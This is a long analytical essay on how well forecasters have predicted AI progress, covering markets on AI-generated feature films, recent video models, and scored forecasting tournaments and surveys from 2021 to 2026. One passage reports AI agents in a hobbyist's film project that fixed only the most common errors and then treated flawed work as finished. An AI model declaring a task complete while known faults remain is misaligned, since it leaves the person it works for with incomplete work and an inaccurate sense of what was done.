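The latest available price, from 18 April 2026, is 26%, down 12 points since May 2025. Sora's closure may have contributed little to the fall, because under a constant hazard rate the shorter time remaining would have lowered the price from 38% to about 27% without any news. But a constant rate is a strange assumption for a technology that improves every few months. If traders thought that a full film was nearly impossible before late 2027, the months without one should hardly have changed their estimate, and the fall to 26% would mean that they had lost some confidence. People can therefore disagree about whether the closure mattered, depending on how they expect the hazard rate to change over time.

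### Can software agents assemble a film?

In February 2024, Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that a language model could write a plot summary and expand it into a 100-point outline, and Sora could then turn each point into a minute of film. He thought this would take gradual improvements rather than a grand breakthrough. In May 2025, a trader proposed a more detailed version. A language model would write scenes and split them into shots, an image model would draw each shot's opening frame, a video model would animate it, and a short program would join the clips.

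Another trader argued that extending a video gets easier as it gets longer. Going from a tenth of a second to one second requires a model to learn a lot about physics, while going from one hour to two requires almost nothing new. If that's right, the years it took to reach one-minute clips are weak evidence of how long it will take to reach two-hour films.

Sceptics replied that a film is more than a long clip. After OpenAI unveiled Sora, a self-described major holder of NO wrote on Astral Codex Ten that characters changed their clothes and hair even in simple scenes, and that this would get far worse with several characters. Terminator2 said no system could keep a story coherent for even five minutes, and that a film also needs acting, pacing and characters who develop.

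Errors build up within a clip because of how most generators work. Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* explains that they start with visual noise and refine it in repeated passes, keeping all the frames consistent with one another. Each extra second gives the model more to keep consistent. Generating the frames one after another takes less computation, and Tianwei Yin, a developer of that method, expected systems to produce five-minute videos during 2026 and hour-long ones not long afterwards.

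However, longer clips may help less than either side assumes. Ordinary films consist mostly of shots that last a few seconds, so an AI film can be assembled from short clips, but its faces, voices and rooms have to stay consistent across hundreds of cuts. If viewers notice an error at 1% of the cuts, a film made from 850 clips has eight or nine such errors.

A hobbyist tried the assembly method in July 2026 and described the result in *can an llm make a feature length movie on its own*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned an adaptation of William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland* and directed eleven other models, which produced pictures, video, narration and music or reviewed the work. The finished film runs for almost 108 minutes and uses 849 of the 6,358 clips that the system generated, or about 13%. At Google's price of 10 cents a second,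 the clips in the film would have cost $645, and all the generated clips $5,146.

The hobbyist called the film a failure. Fable 5 could run the production for hours and fix technical faults without help. But its first storyboard was only 49 minutes long, although the instructions asked for a feature film. Fable 5 also kept putting too much action into eight-second shots. The video models mixed up left and right and gave lines to the wrong characters. A shot that failed once was more likely to fail again. After a typical viewing, the hobbyist wrote about 400 lines of corrections. The agents dealt with the most common problems, then treated the work as finished. One reader found most scenes physically plausible but saw almost no continuity across cuts.

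This is only one attempt by one person, who used cheaper video models for much of it. Another reader pointed to a creator of 20-minute anime episodes who got much better results with more human guidance. Even so, the experiment supports the sceptics about 2026, since joining the clips was the easy part. It also gives some support to the optimists about 2027. An agent that forgets half its instructions or can't judge how long something takes is a nuisance in any kind of work, so AI companies have good reasons to fix these faults even if they don't care about films. The hobbyist expects these faults to be gone by the end of 2027, just before the market's deadline.

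A related Manifold market with an earlier deadline than the film market, *Will it be possible to generate a 1h+ movie from a book*, required an entertaining film by the end of 2025 with no human involved in the process. It stood at 20% in August 2025, with only 19 traders. The adaptation of Hodgson's novel, made half a year after that deadline, still needed a person to watch it repeatedly and list the mistakes.

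FutureSearch considered Alexander's question in mid-2026 and thought a YES very unlikely. One reason it gave was that companies can earn more by selling tools to filmmakers than by replacing them with a single prompt. It also noted that a laboratory could satisfy the rules by building such a system as a demonstration, without ever selling it. FutureSearch also mentioned Google's partnership with the film company A24, worth about $75 million. Google's investment could speed up long AI films, but a studio is likely to want its directors to stay in control.

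### AI video in late 2026

Google's latest video model makes clips of up to 15 seconds. It costs 30% less than before and its clips are more consistent, according to Nangia (2026) in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, adds that the speech sounds more natural and that users can edit a clip through a series of requests.

The Chinese company Sand.ai went further on 25 November with its MAGI-2 model. *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布* (杨, 2026) reports that the model makes up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound and can cut between several shots within one clip. Users can supply up to 20 pictures, videos and recordings to guide how people and places look and sound. MAGI-2 ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard.

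Thirty seconds is half the length of the Sora clips that OpenAI previewed in February 2024, and a tenth of the five minutes that Yin expected. A trader who extrapolated from the Sora preview would have greatly overestimated the length of later clips. Most of the progress was in sound and editing. The early Sora clips were silent, while the new models produce sound and let users correct a mistake without starting again.

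People are also making longer films, all with a good deal of human work:

| Film | Human work or budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Hell Grind*, 95 minutes | Thousands of clips generated by hand, then heavy editing | Far below studio quality, according to FutureSearch |
| *Dreams of Violets*, 75 minutes | Thousands of clips generated by hand, then heavy editing | Far below studio quality, according to FutureSearch |
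| *Critterz* | About $30 million, with people leading the production | Aimed for a premiere at Cannes in 2026 |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | At least $1.5 million | Took about $213,000 in its first week |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | About 31 people | Opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026 |

State of AI's *The Next AI Backlash Will Be Cultural* reports that *Critterz*, an animated film backed by OpenAI, had a budget less than a third of what studios typically spend on one. Making it still involves far more than writing a single prompt.

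*Gods Don't Give Gifts* comes closest to a normal cinema release in the United States. Its maker is Zack London, who runs a YouTube channel called Gossip Goblin (Cheng, 2026, *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*). AI generated every image in it, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). The film is a set of separate short stories on a dying Earth, which probably helps, since few characters have to look the same throughout. Its producer presents it to cinemas as animation, but the Academy ruled that it can't compete for the Oscar for animated features. Anyone writing a market question about "an AI-animated film" would have needed to specify whose definition counted.

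*Sanxingdui*, the first AI feature to reach Chinese cinemas, opened on 23 October. Within a week, its screenings were filling only 0.2% of seats (Chen, 2026, *Chinese and Elon Musk-linked AI films stumble at box office*). One viewer called the plot scattered and fragmented. The article also covers the first instalment, seven minutes long, of an AI version of the *Odyssey* from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk has said he will produce a feature-length AI film by the end of 2026. A 90-minute film would need about a dozen more instalments of that length in two months.

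A good AI-generated film may still not be popular. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022) was that such a film would top the chart of a popular streaming service in June 2029. Forecasters gave a 25% chance of this happening before 21 January 2027 and another 25% to July 2038 or later. The early part of that range now looks too optimistic. A viewer on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu wrote that *Sanxingdui* had "totally traumatized" them.

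## Whether forecasters expect too much or too little progress

Traders who put the animal video market at 93% expected too much progress. People who forecast AI test scores have more often expected too little, sometimes by a very wide margin. Researchers have scored several large sets of AI forecasts since 2021, which provide some evidence on whether forecasters tend to make either mistake.

### Benchmark contests from 2021 to 2023

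In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, asked forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict the best scores on four AI tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of maths contest problems on which the best system scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

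Google announced that score, from its model Minerva, on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high.

The Hypermind forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, and slightly underestimated it on a video recognition test. They slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers still work on deliberately altered pictures.

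Steinhardt and Metaculus users both forecast the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The best scores by then were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a MATH score at or below that level and a 66% chance to an MMLU score at or below that level, so both results were well within the range he expected. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. One participant, who had skipped the question because they already knew GPT-4's score, suspected that showing people the current record had lowered their estimates.

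Metaculus users had meanwhile been forecasting other kinds of progress. In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions for the Metaculus AI Progress tournament, with forecasts ranging from six months to more than six years ahead. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. These questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

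Each forecast gave probabilities for a range of possible values. If forecasters expect neither too much nor too little, about half of the actual values should fall above their medians and about a tenth above their 90th percentiles. The 69 results fitted that pattern overall, because forecasts that were too low on benchmarks roughly offset forecasts that were too high on computing power and numbers of papers. Forecasts were also slightly too high on the economic indicators, though chance could explain that.

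Prieto wasn't sure that all these questions measured AI progress. Some were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations rather than train AI. The number of papers that researchers post in six months may depend more on conference dates than on how fast the field is growing. About 30% of the final forecasts also did no better than spreading the probability evenly over every allowed value, so the tournament is a weak guide to what careful forecasters can do.

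### Four results that forecasters thought unlikely

The best-known evidence of underestimation comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 Superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of their 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of these answers were striking AI results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to them:

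| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. Its six problems require written proofs, so a system can't succeed by guessing a number. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard without solving the sixth problem.

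Some other forecasters came much closer to the right date. The median forecast of 284 people answering Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026, and that question was harder to satisfy because it required an open-source system. Traders in one market put the chance of a gold medal at about 50% a week before the results came out, then lowered it to about 26% because no company had yet said it was trying. They treated the silence as evidence against a gold medal, which makes sense only if a company would normally have spoken by then.

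The tournament's four AI results count against the Superforecasters more like one bad miss than four, because better language models were behind all of them. If the results were independent, the chance of all four, found by multiplying the probabilities in the table, would be about 1 in 32,000. If they were so closely linked that a gold medal guaranteed the other three, the chance would be 2.3%, or 1 in 43.

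The same people expected too much from climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Forecasters who were cautious about all new technology wouldn't have made these mistakes, so the groups' low AI forecasts probably had more to do with AI itself.

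### Why simple rules did so well

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to continue the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

A forecaster who knows the correct odds can still score worse than the no-change rule. Suppose ten unrelated events each have a 5% chance of happening. The rule assigns each one 0%, and a well-informed forecaster assigns each one 5%. There is a 60% chance that none of them happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0025. If one event happens, the rule gets 0.1 and the forecaster gets 0.0925. The forecaster would score better over thousands of questions, but the rule will probably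 score better on any set of ten.

The no-change rule would have done poorly on the AI questions. Someone who gave the Olympiad gold a 0% chance would have had a Brier score of 1, though the Superforecasters' 2.3% would have scored only slightly better, at 0.95.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend. A trader whose estimate is well above or below the trend therefore needs a specific reason, such as a planned release or a test on which scores are near the maximum.

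### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen AI beat many earlier predictions. A group of 421 people then answered a survey by the AI Digest about what would happen in 2025. Most had heard about it through the organisation's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

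| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result for 2025 | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost exact |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Almost exact |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
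| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 means matching a strong human solution, so scores can exceed 1. Some forecasters predicted scores above 1.82, which is higher than the test's estimated maximum.

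The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported that it had scored about 24%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, while the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. Combining the two groups gave a figure that was almost exactly right.

On Cybench, many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because regulators might see them as evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Others said the test was hard but didn't extrapolate from the scores. On SWE-bench Verified, people expected laboratories to raise the score quickly towards its practical limit of about 90%, but progress slowed before then.

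The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an outdated figure. The organisers gave the companies' annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) as $4.7 billion, but they had used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. Forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8 times in a year.

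Over a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average, 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, so forecasters were too confident about revenue as well as too low.

They did less well on OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three questions resolved YES, although the last resolution was debatable. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

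Cotra, who came third in the survey, reported in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts had been too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on revenue. She noted that the usual advice is the opposite, that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical use.

### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low so far. Some of the best evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year survey of AI experts, Superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future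 of AI*.

The experts seem to have been wrong by four or five years, but GPT-5.2's result came from only 15 problems, of which it solved five. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that four earlier models had each solved just one, and three between them. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would have about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15, and if four equally good models tried independently, there would be an 18% chance that at least one would. The forecast was too low under the question's rules either way, but GPT-5.2's score isn't precise enough to show that five years of progress happened at once.

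The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success, which is shorter than the 50% horizon, also look too low. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among Superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

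The experts' forecast was defensible, but it was close to what the slowest of three trends in METR's data implies. If 80% horizons grow at the same rate as 50% horizons, the doubling time since 2019 (196 days) implies an 80% horizon of 3.7 hours by the end of the year. The doubling time since 2023 (131 days) implies 5.8 hours, and the doubling time since 2024 (89 days) implies 10.9 hours.

People who expected the fastest growth had been wrong about the same measure a few months earlier. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. One commenter noted that the fastest curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, reached four hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. The commenter was right, as the best horizon was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. A few weeks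 later, METR's figure for Mythos Preview was more than seven times GPT-5's, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. A bet against an eightfold rise by December 2025 would therefore have won, but would have come close to losing if the deadline had been June 2026.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If this is the 50% horizon and a work week is 40 hours, it is well above Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. At the same growth rate, the 80% horizon would rise from Mythos Preview's level to eight hours in about five months. The LEAP panel's median Superforecaster expected it to reach eight hours in 2028,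 the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

Some of the growth in 2026 came from an acceleration that earlier data couldn't have shown. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration by helping with research, but had no decisive evidence. Cotra had forecast that the best score on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, roughly in line with the trend. Epoch AI reported in its 11 November newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had already reached 174.

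AI has also caught up with Superforecasters sooner than many people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were about level with Superforecasters. This is consistent with the view of the Superforecasters who expected AI to overtake them in 2028, because the results didn't show that AI was better.

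### Ten predictions, scored after seven months

Cotra also made ten predictions about practical tasks in January 2026. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five harder ones about 20%. In August, she scored them in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

| Area | 80% prediction | By 13 August | 20% prediction | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
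| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from a paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a poor but playable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good text game or visual novel | Not yet |
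| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

Several AI systems got a perfect score at the July Olympiad. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the papers themselves. She judged her prediction about a paper ambiguous, though she thought AI had beaten it "in spirit".

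Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table alone is weak evidence for this. If each task had a constant hazard rate matching her January forecast, about 3.7 of the ten should have been done by mid-August. Three or four were, depending on how one counts the doubtful cases. But if Cotra expected most of the successes to come late in the year, three or four by August would be more than she expected.

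The unfinished tasks included organising a child's birthday party. AI companies had the parts needed, but Cotra couldn't find an example of an AI doing the whole job. She thought it might take more setup and money than the party is worth. Nobody had published an example of an AI-planned wedding either, even though plenty of couples would pay for one. Planning a wedding takes months of dealing with people, and a single mistake can be expensive.

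### Too low on benchmarks, too high on everything else?

The tournament results and Prieto's analysis suggest that people expect too little from AI on benchmarks and too much from product launches and real-world effects, but the later results only partly fit this pattern.

Forecasts for 2025 were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and almost exact on two. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. According to a commenter on tdo's post, it forecast 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%, and the best score had reached only 80.9% by the end of the year. In May 2025, the writer of Epoch AI's analysis expected the FrontierMath score to clearly pass 50% by December, and later wrote that even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. The score reached only 40.7%. Both forecasters followed AI closely and expected more progress than the typical survey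 respondent, so following AI closely doesn't always prevent overestimates.

Revenue was another exception, this time outside the benchmarks. Forecasters underestimated it by nearly half, and it was the survey's clearest measure of whether people found AI worth paying for. They overestimated public concern, which fits the summary. The two results don't conflict, because AI can be useful without becoming many voters' main worry.

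There is even less evidence about releases, because the questions in the large scored studies were mostly about capabilities and numbers. Traders were too optimistic about a GPT-6 release by June 2026 and about realistic animal video, but by August 2024 they had become too pessimistic about Sora. Most of the State of AI Report's incorrect predictions were wrong mainly about timing. These examples support some caution about tight deadlines, but not lowering the probability of every launch by a fixed amount.

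Whether forecasters expect too much or too little progress may depend on what has to happen for a question to resolve YES. A laboratory can raise a benchmark score by itself, sometimes with a model it has already finished. An AI organising a wedding has to work with caterers, guests and a venue. Revenue growth also requires other people to act, but millions of customers can subscribe within days, and the total doesn't depend on any one of them.

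### How the choice of questions affects the result

Question writers tend to choose tests that AI still does badly on, since a forecast is of little use when scores are already near 100%. They also usually ask about the best score so far, which can only rise. If the best score is 7% and someone forecasts 14%, the forecast can be at most 7 points too high, but up to 86 points too low. Forecasts can therefore be too low on average even if most people slightly overestimate progress on most tests.

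They also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Companies can train models on such tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, so these skills often improve fastest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. It asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters might have a reputation for expecting too much progress if they had spent the past five years predicting results on tasks like these.

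Cotra has the same concern about her own list. She chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks that also made them easier for AI to achieve. Her predictions about maths, where a computer can check a proof, have come true fastest.

Another problem is that results on different tests are linked. A model that reasons better can raise scores in maths, programming and cybersecurity in the same month. The 421 people in the 2025 survey gave thousands of answers, but all of them were about the same year of progress. If one laboratory had delayed a major model until January, forecasts for several tests could have been too high instead of too low. Surveying more people wouldn't fix this, but collecting forecasts for more years would help.

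### What the studies cover

Most of the scored forecasts looked further ahead than a six-month market does:

| Study | Time from forecast to result |
|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contests, 2022 and 2023 results | 10 to 11 months |
| Metaculus AI Progress tournament | 6 months to over 6 years |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, resolved questions | Up to about 3 years |
| AI Digest survey | About a year |
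| LEAP forecast of METR's 80% horizon | About 8 months |
| Cotra's predictions for 2026 | Nearly a year, scored after 7 months |

Only the Metaculus tournament included questions with a horizon of about six months. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts less than a year ahead were more accurate than those about two years ahead. He grouped the errors by subject, so his results on bias combine short and long forecasts.

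An error about the rate of progress matters much less over a short period. Suppose forecasters expect time horizons to double every seven months, but the actual doubling time is 4.3 months. The true horizon will be more than nine times the forecast after three years, but only 1.45 times the forecast after six months. The Superforecasters' results from 2022 therefore do not justify a large correction to a six-month estimate, even if people still misjudge the pace of progress in the same way.

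Delays matter more over six months than over three years, whether a company releases a model late or METR measures it late.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. These tournaments would produce more resolved forecasts. Organisers could make them more useful by including release dates and practical tasks as well as benchmarks, and by recording each forecast again every month.

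### Whom to trust

A trader who can't tell which way forecasters lean would probably gain little by following the group with the best record in the 2022 tournament. On its AI questions, domain experts gave the four surprising results higher probabilities than Superforecasters did. But across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which chance could explain. Experts and Superforecasters were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

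Steinhardt's ranking for 2023 put Metaculus and himself first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its Superforecasters and finally Hypermind. But he based it on only two questions. The tournament had asked about 2024, so he had to compare its forecasts with what Metaculus users expected a year later, which partly measured how closely the tournament agreed with Metaculus. He thought experts did better when they wrote down careful forecasts than when they guessed in conversation.

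The groups' views also change. In late 2025, LEAP's experts tended to predict more progress than its Superforecasters when the two disagreed. By spring 2026, the Superforecasters expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success two years sooner than the experts did. Raising every Superforecaster's estimate because of the 2022 results would therefore correct for a view that many of them no longer hold.

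Beliefs about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive don't identify the best short-range forecasters either. In the 2025 survey, people who expected it by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. Their forecasts on the five benchmarks scored −0.014 on average, compared with +0.059 for the other group, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good at forecasting, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

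Some individuals with very short timelines did well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, although each lost points by expecting too much progress on at least one benchmark. It also notes that the respondents' median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which would "naively" suggest that 2030 is on track. But people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same results would support their dates too. People who agree that a score will reach 80% can still disagree about whether a system with that score could run a company.

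Similarly, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

Identifying the best individual forecasters would take far more questions than anyone has scored. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.02 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average difference would be twice its standard error only after about 400 unrelated questions, and the 2025 survey had five benchmark questions.

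The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.
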